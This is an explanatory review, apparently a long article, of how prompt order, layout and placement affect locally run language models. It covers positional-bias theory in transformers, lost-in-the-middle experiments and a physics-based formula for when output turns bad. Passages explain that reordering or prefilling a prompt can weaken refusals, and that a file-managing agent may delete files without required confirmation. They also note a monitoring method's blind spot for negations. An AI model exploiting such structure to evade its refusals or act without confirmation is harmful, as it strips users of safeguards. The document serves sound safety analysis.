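# How Prompt Order and Structure Change the Behaviour of Locally Run Language Models

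## What a locally run model reads, and which parts can change

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. The prompt usually has several parts: standing instructions, worked examples, documents, earlier messages and a question. The same model can answer the same question differently if the order, layout or position of these parts changes. In many experiments only the accuracy of the answers changes, but in others the change determines whether the model refuses a harmful request, or whether software acting on the model's output deletes a file.

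The problem is most serious for models that people run on their own hardware, because whoever runs the model decides how the prompt looks, and no outside company checks the answer before it takes effect.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer cuts the prompt into these pieces. Android Authority assumed roughly four characters per token in its speed tests of Gemini Nano 4, Google's model for phones. At that rate, a prompt of 1,000 tokens is somewhat under 700 words of English.

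The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions, some much more than others. How much it uses from an earlier token depends on what that token is and where it appears, so order can affect the result.

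The software can pick each token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is a number called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.55 and 0.45. With sampling, two runs of an identical prompt can differ by chance, and a tester has to separate that variation from the effect of reordering. Greedy decoding removes the random variation, but a tiny shift in the probabilities can still change the whole response. If the first token of a refusal leads the first token of a compliant answer by 0.51 to 0.49, such a shift can swap them, and everything the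 model writes afterwards builds on the new first token.

The model can also take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, counting both prompt and answer. This limit is called the context window. Apple's notes for app developers, *Foundation Models updates*, give a limit of 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 characters, for the model built into Apple devices. When a conversation outgrows the window, the app's developer decides what to remove. Larger windows need more memory because the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache. Prakash (2026) explains in *Local AI Weekly #11* that the local engine llama.cpp can now store this cache in 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones but are slightly less precise.

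### One conversation as a single string

Suppose a small accounting firm runs an assistant on its own server and lets it list, move and delete files. An employee asks which folder is largest, and the assistant names the invoices folder. The employee then types, "Free some space on the shared drive." The screen now shows two messages from the employee and one reply.

The model receives something longer, as one unbroken string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, stresses that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens for the model to continue, whether or not its developers trained it for chat. A chat template produces this sequence by wrapping each message in markers that show its role: system for the operator's standing instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's own. For the accounting firm, the string might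 look like this.

| Part, in order | What stands in the string | On the employee's screen? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A marker that opens the system turn, then a rule: "Never delete a file until the user has confirmed it by name." | No |
| Demonstration | A sample request to tidy a photo folder, with a sample answer that lists three duplicates and asks which to remove | No |
| Document | The firm's storage notice: "The drive is 95% full. Invoices older than seven years may go." | No |
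| History | The earlier question and reply, each with its role marker | Yes |
| Question | A marker that opens the user's turn, then the request to free some space | Yes |
| Cue to answer | A marker that opens the assistant's turn, with nothing after it | No |

Someone chose this arrangement, and the firm's software could equally have put the storage notice next to the question, or placed the demonstration in the conversation history as if it had really happened.

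The markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two models that different teams trained from the same base, Mistral-7B. One model's template puts opening and closing instruction markers around every user message and no marker before the reply. The other's, for Zephyr, puts a role marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The right template normally comes with the model. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, the tokenizer stores it.

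Without the cue at the end of the string, Hugging Face notes, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. An operator can also write the opening words of the reply, which the model then continues. Developers do this to get tidy output, for instance by starting the reply with an opening bracket. Anyone who runs a model locally can change any character of the string, including those that a hosted chat service would not let a customer change.

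### Local deployment in late 2026

Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user or their organisation controls, such as a phone, laptop or company server, without a provider's checks on input and output. It mostly uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download.

The best-known figures for local use come from Ollama, a company whose free tool downloads and starts models with a single command. Its chief executive, Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, put its users at about 10 million developers a month in November and said that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it installed on desktops. Morgan has a product to sell, and the 85% figure does not show how many people at each company use it. Not all of the use is local, because the same command can also send work to larger models in Ollama's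 cloud, as SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) describes. The figures support the claim that local use is common among developers, but they do not show how many models are run locally.

The scale is even larger on phones. McCullough (2026), writing for Google in *Gemma 4*, reported that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices. At the high end, Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, describes new desktops and laptops from Nvidia, AMD and PC makers that are built to run models locally. The best versions have 128GB of memory.

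People give fairly consistent reasons for running models locally. Morgan reports that business leaders ask above all where their data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. Ackerman adds that a local model might save subscription fees of $20 to $200 a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists both privacy and availability where the internet connection is unreliable.

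Many of these models now use tools as well as chat. A model connected to tools is called an agent. It writes a command in an agreed format, software carries out the command, and the result goes back into the prompt, so a bad output can lead to a bad action as well as bad text. Gemma 4, Google's open model, can call tools while running entirely on a developer's computer, and SiliconANGLE names OpenClaw and Hermes among the agents that people run on top of Ollama.

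A local user gives up controls that sit outside the model. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes how Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts; a downloaded model comes with no such filter, and nobody can revoke access to it. In their framework, Tse and colleagues at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI add that the developer cannot see how people use the model or push out a repair. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, whereas a hosting company can fix a fault for everyone at once. Operators can add their own filters, but they have to build and maintain them.

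Tse and colleagues conclude that once a model's weights are public, safety training is the only one of the developer's mitigations that still applies. Safety training shifts the model's probabilities so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other answer, by predicting the next token from the whole string, so changing the string, including its order, can weaken the refusal. On a hosted service, an output filter might catch the delete command, but the accounting firm's server has no such filter, so the command runs.

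The model in the file may also differ from the one its original developer tested. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The spring 2026 edition of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes about half of all downloads from the platform to models by individuals or by groups without a clear home country. A large laboratory's published safety test of its own release may be a poor guide to how such a model behaves.

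Apple's built-in model only partly fits this description. It runs on the device, but Apple supplies guardrails with it and replaces the model when the owner updates the operating system. An Apple engineer confirmed in the Apple developer-forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that an app cannot keep using a particular version. Owners therefore receive Apple's fixes, but a prompt that worked well before an update may behave differently after it, even if its text hasn't changed. Apple advises developers to retest their prompts after each update.

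### Order, format, placement and wording

On the first turn of a conversation there is no history, and the accounting firm's prompt has four blocks: the rule, the demonstration, the storage notice and the request. If the firm puts all four into a single user message, it can arrange them in 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The rule comes first in 6 of these and the request comes last in 6, including 2 orders where both are true. The rule comes before the storage notice in 12. Adding a fifth block would bring the total to 120.

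An order effect is a change in output when the prompt's blocks are rearranged but their wording stays the same. A format effect is a change in output when only the layout, separators or labels differ, for example, when "Rule:" becomes "RULE –" or a row of hyphens replaces a blank line between blocks.

Placement is the role a block belongs to. The firm could keep its rule in the system prompt or move it into the user's message. Moving it usually changes the order too, which makes results hard to interpret, but a tester can change placement alone. If the rule is the last sentence of the system turn, moving it to the start of the user's turn keeps the words in the same order and changes only where the role markers fall.

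A wording change replaces words in the prompt, as when the rule becomes "Ask the user to confirm each file by name before deleting it." In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied wording changes in three open models small enough for a laptop, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They varied only the instruction and kept the model, input, decoding and answer format fixed. In one of their three tasks, the model judges whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One instruction was neutral, and the other three drew attention to support, contradiction or missing information. The researchers measured the share of sentence pairs that received more than one label across the four instructions, and checked whether the labels moved in the direction of the instruction. Across the three tasks, the instructions changed the models'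 judgments and the evidence they selected. This is good evidence that wording steers small models, but weaker evidence that the models are unstable, because an instruction to look for contradictions is arguably a different request. Reordering and reformatting test stability more cleanly because they keep the words of the task the same.

### When a reordering changes the meaning

Some rearrangements change the task. "Check the file, then delete it" and "delete the file, then check it" contain the same two commands, but a model should treat them differently. Moving a block can also change the task if the block refers to its neighbours with phrases such as "the text above" or "otherwise". Conflicting instructions are also unsafe to swap, because a sensible reader takes the later one as a correction of the earlier.

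The accounting firm's blocks look independent, except that the demonstration's sample request about photos reads like a second job if it follows the real request with no label. Each block therefore needs a label that moves with it. Moving a rule from the system role to the user's message may also change its meaning. The system role is for directives about how the model should act, so a rule in the user's message may look like the user's own preference, which the user is free to drop. A practical check is to show both versions to a person who has seen neither. If that person would give the same correct answer to each, the prompts are equivalent for the test.

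### Unsafe outputs and inconsistent ones

An output is unsafe when it contains a harmful answer or a forbidden action, such as a delete command that the employee has not confirmed. The unsafe rate is the share of runs with an unsafe output. Outputs are inconsistent when equivalent prompts lead to different verdicts, and the flip rate is the share of test items whose verdict changes between two such prompts. An assistant that deletes the invoices without confirmation in all 24 orders is consistent but unsafe. If it instead recommends archiving the photos first in one order and the invoices first in another, and asks for confirmation both times, it is inconsistent but harmless.

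Changing the order can also change which requests produce unsafe outputs without changing the unsafe rate. Suppose the firm tries 100 requests in two orders and finds 10 unsafe outputs in each, so the unsafe rate is 10% both times. If the same 10 requests failed in both orders, the flip rate is zero. If no request failed in both, the flip rate is 20%, and a list of dangerous requests based on one order would miss every failure in the other.

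A failure that occurs in few orders can still be a high risk for a given user. If a request leads to an unconfirmed deletion in just 1 of the 24 orders, a tester who tries one order at random has about a 4% chance of finding it. But software normally assembles its prompts in one fixed order, so an office whose software uses that order will have the unconfirmed deletion whenever the request comes up.

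## Theory: why position matters inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a series of layers, often several dozen. After the top layer, the vector of the last token in the prompt determines the probabilities for the next token. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 work out how much each position in the prompt influences that vector. They identify one effect that favours early tokens and two that favour recent ones.

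### Three tokens and a mask

Within a layer, attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Its formula is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer uses learned weights to compute three tables, Q, K and V, from the current vectors. Each table has one row per token, which holds the token's query in Q, its key in K and its value in V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens, and the score is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, so scores of 1, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Each token's output is the average of the values, using the weights in its row.

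On its own, the formula ignores token order. The causal mask and position encodings make order matter. The mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers use the mask because a model learns by predicting each next token, and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. Position encodings adjust the scores according to the positions of the two tokens.

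The mask is enough to make order matter. Suppose three tokens stand for the accounting firm's rule, its storage notice and the employee's request, in that order, and each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can reach. After one layer the request's vector is an equal mix of all three, and swapping the rule with the notice would leave it unchanged. The other two vectors do depend on the order. The rule, in first place, can draw only on itself and stays pure, while the notice becomes half rule and half notice. In the second layer the request averages over these mixed vectors, so the rule's share of the result is:

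(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18, or about 61%

The notice has 28% and the request has 11%. If the first two tokens swap places, the notice has 61% and the rule has 28%.

### Early tokens gain influence with depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They treat the mask as a network of arrows, one from each token to every token that can attend to it, and follow the routes information can take through the layers. In a model made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of every later vector approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. After t layers, the share of the token at position j is at most a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where ε is a small positive number.

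In the proof, every layer moves some weight to the first token because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. None of that weight moves back, because the first token can attend only to itself. The resulting bias towards the start is called primacy, and it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A sliding window, which limits each token to a fixed number of tokens before it, slows the drift towards the start but doesn't stop it.

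Relative position encodings work against primacy. The simplest kind subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so within one layer the attention weight falls exponentially with distance. Wu and colleagues show that over t layers, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx). The binomial coefficient counts the routes through the layers between the two tokens and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Influence peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With 24 layers, the most influential token is about 228 places back when m = 0.1 and about 37 when m = 0.5. Doubling the number of layers doubles these distances.

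Most current open models use a different encoding called RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues found that RoPE gives a similar but much gentler decay, at least in the simplified case they could analyse. They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks were more strongly biased towards early items under every encoding tested.

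However, real models don't ignore everything after the first token, and Wu and colleagues named this mismatch with their proof as an open problem. The proof leaves out a standard part of every transformer.

### Residual connections favour recent tokens

The missing part is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps a copy of what it already held. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as the blend (1 − λ)I + λA, where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is attention's share. Multiplying the blends of all layers gives each token's influence on the last token.

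For the three tokens above, the influence on the last token works out as follows, in rounded percentages.

| Layers | Attention only: first / second / third token | Half attention, half residual: first / second / third token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 17 / 17 / 67 |
| 2 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 32 / 24 / 44 |
| 3 | 79 / 18 / 4 | 45 / 25 / 30 |

With two or three layers and a residual connection, the middle token has the least influence.

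Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the trends in this table hold widely. Their main assumption is that, for any cutoff k, an earlier token puts at least as much of its attention on the first k tokens as a later token does. Adding a layer then never reduces the share of weight on the first k tokens. A stronger residual connection (a smaller λ) shifts weight towards recent tokens, as does a position encoding that favours nearby ones.

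The assumption can easily fail in a single prompt, for example when a late token attends strongly to a rule at the top. The researchers therefore apply it to attention averaged over many prompts, where they found only rare and tiny violations. Their results describe a model's general tendency and may not hold for a particular prompt.

They compared the theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, on three collections of text. They measured each input token's influence by how sharply the probability of the model's predicted next token responded to a small change in that input token. The average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means moving all the weight from one end of the prompt to the other. Without residual connections, it was 0.62. This close fit doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that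 of training, because the researchers measured λ in the trained models and, for models with RoPE, also used averages of the trained attention.

### An exact curve for an untrained network

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studies a network before training, when its weights are random. Queries and keys are then unrelated, so all attention scores are close to zero and each token averages evenly over itself and everything before it. Let x be a token's position, from just above 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. The influence density at x is the token's influence divided by the influence it would have if all tokens had equal influence, so the density averages 1 over the prompt.

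Without residual connections, the derivation goes layer by layer:

- With one layer, the last token averages evenly over the whole prompt, so the density is 1 everywhere.
- With two layers, the last token averages over tokens at every position z, and each of those has already averaged over the stretch from 0 to z with density 1/z. Only tokens at or after x can carry information from x, so the density is the integral of 1/z from x to 1, which is ln(1/x).
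- With three layers, the density is the integral of (1/z) · ln(z/x) from x to 1. Substituting u = ln(z/x) turns this into the integral of u from 0 to ln(1/x), which is (ln 1/x)²/2.

Each further layer adds one more integration of the same kind, so for H layers the density is:

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For H = 3, the density is about 10.6 at x = 0.01, 0.24 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 10th token therefore has about 44 times the influence of the 500th. The first tenth of the prompt accounts for about 60% of all influence, and the second half for about 3%.

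Residual connections change the curve by letting information skip layers. Let α be attention's share in each layer, the same quantity as λ but equal in all layers. The routes that use attention in r of the H layers and skip the rest have a total weight of C(H, r) · α^r · (1 − α)^(H−r), and they contribute the density for r layers. The route that skips every layer starts and ends at the last token, which gives that token an extra share of (1 − α)^H.

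With H = 3 and α = 0.5, the density is about 3.4 at x = 0.01 and 0.66 at x = 0.5, and it falls to 0.375 just before the end. The last token has an additional one eighth of all influence, which in a 1,000-token prompt is 125 times an average token's share. Influence therefore starts high, declines through the prompt and jumps at the end, which gives the U shape, although its right arm is only one token wide.

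That narrow arm limits what the formula can explain. In a chat prompt, the last token is usually part of the closing marker, not the user's request. The arm's height also depends heavily on α. With 24 layers, the extra share is one part in 17 million at α = 0.5 and 29% at α = 0.05.

Chowdhury checked the curve on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with half a billion parameters. The formula's ranking of the positions almost exactly matched the measured ranking, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. This is compatible with the finding that RoPE favours recent tokens in trained models, since rotating random queries and keys leaves them random.

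Training the network raised the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. The advantage at the end also spread from the closing marker to the last 10 to 15% of the prompt. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't remove the valley. The evidence comes from small models: the Qwen2 network and two versions of GPT-2.

Chowdhury also calls the U shape structurally inevitable, which seems too strong. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) analyses a related model and finds that neither the causal mask nor the residual connection forces a U shape by itself.

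### The 2023 experiment

These theories are attempts to explain a result from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The study used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained one question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers moved that passage to different places in the prompt and measured accuracy with greedy decoding.

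Accuracy was usually highest with the answer at the start or the end and lowest with it in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Versions of the same models with larger context windows did no better on prompts that also fit in the smaller window.

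The researchers also tried putting the question both before and after the material. In a simpler task, where the model had to look up a random key in a list, this raised the worst-case accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 16K version from 45.6% to 100%. The repetition barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

One result fits poorly with a purely architectural explanation. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 showed the U shape, but the 7-billion version was biased only towards recent passages, although it also has a causal mask and residual connections.

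### Retests on newer models

Newer models do much better on the original kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document set-up with 500 questions per language and the answer in five positions. In English, the spread, or difference between the best and worst scores over equivalent prompts, was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for Qwen3-32B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models' scores still formed a slight U shape across positions. With 500 questions, however, chance alone could produce a spread of two or three points, so the evidence of a remaining effect is clearest for the smallest model, whose spread reached 9.8 points in Spanish. DeepSeek models that wrote out long reasoning before answering had flatter curves.

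In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, placing a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt filled with other text. When the other text consisted of solved problems, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 90% with the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt and 4% with it in the middle. When the other text was unrelated prose, placing the problem in the middle caused almost no loss at 8,000 tokens but a 30-point loss at 64,000.

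Four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, mostly coped when the problem they had to answer was surrounded by solved problems. When it was in the middle of a set of unanswered problems, they lost between 16 and 56 points, even though three of the four reasoned at length before answering.

Li and colleagues moved a document that held the answer, while Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself, so the two studies measure different things. Models can easily confuse a question with others around it, and across the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate this confusion from an effect of position. Repeating the problem at the end of the 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal score, which shows that they could still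 solve it. Their study has only 50 problems per condition and never places the target at the start, so it can't show whether the curve is U-shaped.

Other tests found different patterns. *HELMET* (2024) used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end, and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images with the help of retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the right passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. The first result suggests putting a safety rule near the end of a prompt, while the second suggests putting it at the start.

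### How much comes from training

Such differences are hard to explain by the mask and the residual connection alone, since the models share both. Training is a likely cause. Wu and colleagues saw a U shape in their small networks only when the training data had the answer at the first or last position and the model had a position encoding.

A second paper titled *Lost in the Middle* (2025), by Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, attributes the U shape mainly to the training tasks. Training on tasks that need information from far back produced primacy, training on tasks that need mostly recent information produced recency, and training on both produced the U. The architecture also mattered, because processing text strictly from left to right strengthened primacy.

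Further training on long texts can also make a model better at using facts in the middle of a prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the open model Hunyuan-A13B during such training. At first the model gave low probabilities to correct answers when the relevant fact lay 30 to 80% of the way through the prompt. This weakness eased as training went on.

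Most plausibly, the architecture gives every model a starting bias, which training then strengthens, weakens or reshapes. A retrained version of a model may therefore have a different position curve from the original.

### From influence to unsafe output

None of these studies measured refusals or forbidden actions. The theories describe how much influence a position has, but whether that influence makes a deletion more likely depends on the text in that position. If the accounting firm's storage notice comes first, primacy may give more weight to the sentence saying old invoices may be deleted, whereas putting the rule first may strengthen the demand for confirmation.

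Even the link between influence and accuracy is uncertain. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between their curves and task failures to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures how well a model retrieves a fact. Great influence also does not change the outcome when either a refusal or a compliant answer is far ahead, unlike in the earlier example, where the two were nearly level at 0.51 to 0.49. A separate formula for when a small offline model starts producing bad output addresses this tipping point more directly.

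The theories suggest that a model may be less reliable at following a rule in the middle of a long prompt, or a system prompt that moves further from the end as the conversation grows. Whether a rule is safer at the start or the end depends on the model's depth, residual strength, position encoding and training. Some refusal tests have found a recency effect, which is consistent with the theory but could not have been predicted from the causal mask alone.

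## Theory: a formula for when a small offline model turns to bad output

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for the number of acceptable outputs a model produces before its first bad one. They are mainly concerned with models that run offline, whose users have no cloud filter to catch a bad answer. In *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), a report on the work by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, Johnson says such models appeal most to doctors who cannot send patient data to the cloud, lawyers protecting confidentiality, and soldiers without coverage.

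The theory began with a single attention head, the smallest unit of a transformer that carries out attention. Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* gave the first formula in April 2025. Later that year, their *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* linked the formula to the physics of interacting spins. Their *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, warns that the early part of a response can be fluent and correct, so users and automated checks may notice nothing until after the harm occurs.

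In February 2026 the two physicists posted a preprint about offline devices, in which they tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The journal *Patterns* published the study on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The versions differ most clearly in the number of models tested, which Europa Press reports as seven for the published study.

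Johnson and Huo use "bad" broadly to cover text that is wrong, repetitive or off-topic, as well as accurate answers that are dangerous.

### One attention head, step by step

A prompt is a sequence of pieces P₁, P₂ and so on. Each piece is a token or, in a coarser reading, a phrase or sentence, and has a fixed vector. B is the vector for good output and D is the vector for bad output. To keep the algebra short, Johnson and Huo use each piece's vector as its query, key and value. Attention then averages all the vectors in the sequence, giving more weight to those that match the last piece. This average is the context vector c, and the next output is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with c. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

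Let n* be the number of good outputs before the first bad one. The derivation takes five steps:

- After n good outputs, the sequence is the prompt followed by n copies of B. The last piece is a B, so B is the query.
- Attention gives each prompt piece Pᵢ a weight proportional to exp(Pᵢ·B), and each copy of B a weight proportional to exp(B·B).
- The context vector is therefore c = [Σ exp(Pᵢ·B) Pᵢ + n exp(B·B) B] / Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights.
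- The output turns bad when c·D overtakes c·B, which happens when c·(D − B) reaches zero. Z is positive and does not affect when this happens, so it drops out.
- Solving for n gives the formula.

n* = [Σ exp(Pᵢ·B) Pᵢ·(B − D)] / [exp(B·B) B·(D − B)]

The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours good output over bad, and the denominator measures how far each new good output pushes the context vector towards D. n* is the result rounded up to a whole number, because the head cannot produce a fraction of an output.

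Good output can favour bad output only if B matches D better than it matches itself, because the denominator is positive only when B·D is greater than B·B. Two vectors of equal length can never meet this condition, since their dot product is largest when they are identical. A delayed turn in this model therefore requires D to be longer than B. If the condition fails and the prompt favours B, each good output reinforces the next and the output never turns bad. If the prompt favours D, the first output is bad.

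The 2025 preprint uses other letters, G for good and B for bad, and subtracts the number of good words already in the prompt. The sum above covers these words automatically, because each B in the prompt adds exactly −1 to the result. When one vector P can stand in for the whole prompt, the formula shortens to:

n* ≈ exp[B·(P − B)] · P·(B − D) / [B·(D − B)]

Because of the exponential, a prompt that points more strongly towards B can delay the turn by a very large number of outputs. Johnson and Huo concluded from the same algebra that politeness makes almost no difference, because the vectors for "please" and "thank you" are roughly at right angles to those for the subject under discussion and so add almost nothing to the sum. Their 2025 preprint tested neither claim on a real model. They checked the formula by running the same one-head system numerically, which also gave n* = 10. This confirms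 the algebra but is not evidence about language models.

### A worked example

The February preprint has an example with two-number vectors: A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation so far is ACCA, where A and C are neither good nor bad output. A constant called T_eff can divide all the dot products in the exponents, as √d does in the ordinary attention formula. T_eff is 1 in this example and is unrelated to the sampling temperature.

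D − B is (0.1, 0.5), so B·(D − B) = 0.08 and a delayed turn is possible. The length of D is about 1.03 and that of B is 0.8. The table shows the formula worked through for two versions of C.

| Step | C = (0.2, 0.2) | C = (−0.2, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each A adds exp(0.32) × 0.11 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Each C adds exp(C·B) × C·(B − D) | −0.141 | 0.102 |
| Top line: two As and two Cs | 0.021 | 0.507 |
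| Bottom line: exp(0.64) × 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Top line divided by bottom line | 0.14 | 3.34 |
| n* | 1 | 4 |

The head gives one good output before turning bad with the first version of C, and four with the second. The Cs are not bad output in either version, but in the first they lean slightly towards D and almost cancel the effect of the As.

### Reordering fixed pieces

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the explicit formula gives the same n* for ACCA, AACC and every other arrangement of these pieces. Taken alone, it predicts no order effect, although Johnson and Huo present order as one of their most important findings.

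Order does matter for the first output. The derivation assumes that the last piece in the sequence is a B, which becomes true only after the head has produced one. Before that, the query is the last piece of the prompt. Take the first version of C again. If the prompt ends in A, the balance in favour of B is:

2 × exp(0.25) × 0.11 − 2 × exp(0.02) × 0.12 ≈ +0.038

The first output is good, as the table says. If the prompt ends in C, the weights change and the balance becomes:

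2 × exp(0.02) × 0.11 − 2 × exp(0.08) × 0.12 ≈ −0.036

Now the first output is bad, and D then reinforces itself. Of the six arrangements, the three that end in A each give one good output, and the three that end in C give none. This is an order effect in the strict sense, because the same four pieces give different results depending on their order. It also shows that the 2025 preprint's claim of an exact formula for any prompt needs the condition that the first output is good.

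However, the order matters only in which piece comes last, so AACC and CAAC behave alike. With the second version of C, both A and C favour B, and all six arrangements start with good output. In this model, the order changes the outcome only when the prompt leaves the two kinds of output close together.

### Testing the formula on real models

A real model has no ready-made vectors for good and bad output, so Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, built them from sample phrases. For the prompt "Is the Earth flat?", they ran six phrases such as "The Earth is round" through the model and averaged the vectors from its second-to-last layer to get B. They got D in the same way from six phrases such as "The Earth is flat". The conversation's vector, c, is the average over its tokens in that layer, and the sign of c·(D − B) shows whether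 the model leans towards good or bad output. The method involves no training or fitting, but someone has to choose the phrases.

They applied it to seven models: two sizes of GPT-2 from OpenAI, three of Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and two of OPT from Meta. Six have 124 to 410 million parameters, and the seventh, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion. The prompts were the question about the Earth, "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", with a question about the capital of France as a control.

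For each prompt, the researchers had the model generate one token by greedy decoding and then compared the two dot products. They predicted an immediate turn if the dot product with D was at least as large as the other, and a delayed turn otherwise. Excluding the control, the prediction was right for 19 of the 21 pairs of model and prompt. Without two pairs that lay close to the boundary, it was right for 18 of 19. Europa Press also reports 18 of 19 for the *Patterns* study, so the published figure probably leaves out the same two pairs.

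This count is weaker evidence than it looks because the observed turn, like the predicted one, is calculated from the model's internal vectors. The observed turn is the first token at which the dot product with D is at least as large as the dot product with B. Agreement therefore shows that one measurement of the vectors matches a later one, but it doesn't show that the model wrote something bad.

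Checking the generated text is more informative. The researchers had the six smaller models continue each prompt for 300 tokens and rated every sentence good or bad using written rules. The formula's prediction of whether the output would turn bad immediately matched these ratings in 16 of 18 pairs. Always predicting an immediate turn would have matched 13 of 18, because small models often go wrong in the first sentence.

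The formula correctly predicted every immediate turn, so both errors were false alarms. It must therefore have predicted an immediate turn in 15 pairs, 13 of them correctly, and a delayed turn in the other three, all correctly. Its whole advantage over always guessing an immediate turn comes from those three pairs. A forecaster with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each pair would score 16 or better about 9% of the time. Even that figure assumes the 18 pairs are independent, but they share three prompts and three model families. Johnson and Huo compare their score of 19 out of 21 with a coin toss, which makes the result look much more striking.

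Both false alarms came from negation. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their averaged vectors lie close together. This is a serious weakness in a safety monitor, because refusals and safety rules are full of negations. In the accounting firm's case, "I will delete the invoices" could be hard to tell from "I will not delete the invoices".

The tests also provide little evidence about the numerical value of n*. They compare immediate turns to bad output with delayed ones, so they cannot show whether a forecast of four good sentences is more accurate than a forecast of forty.

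### How order gets into a real model

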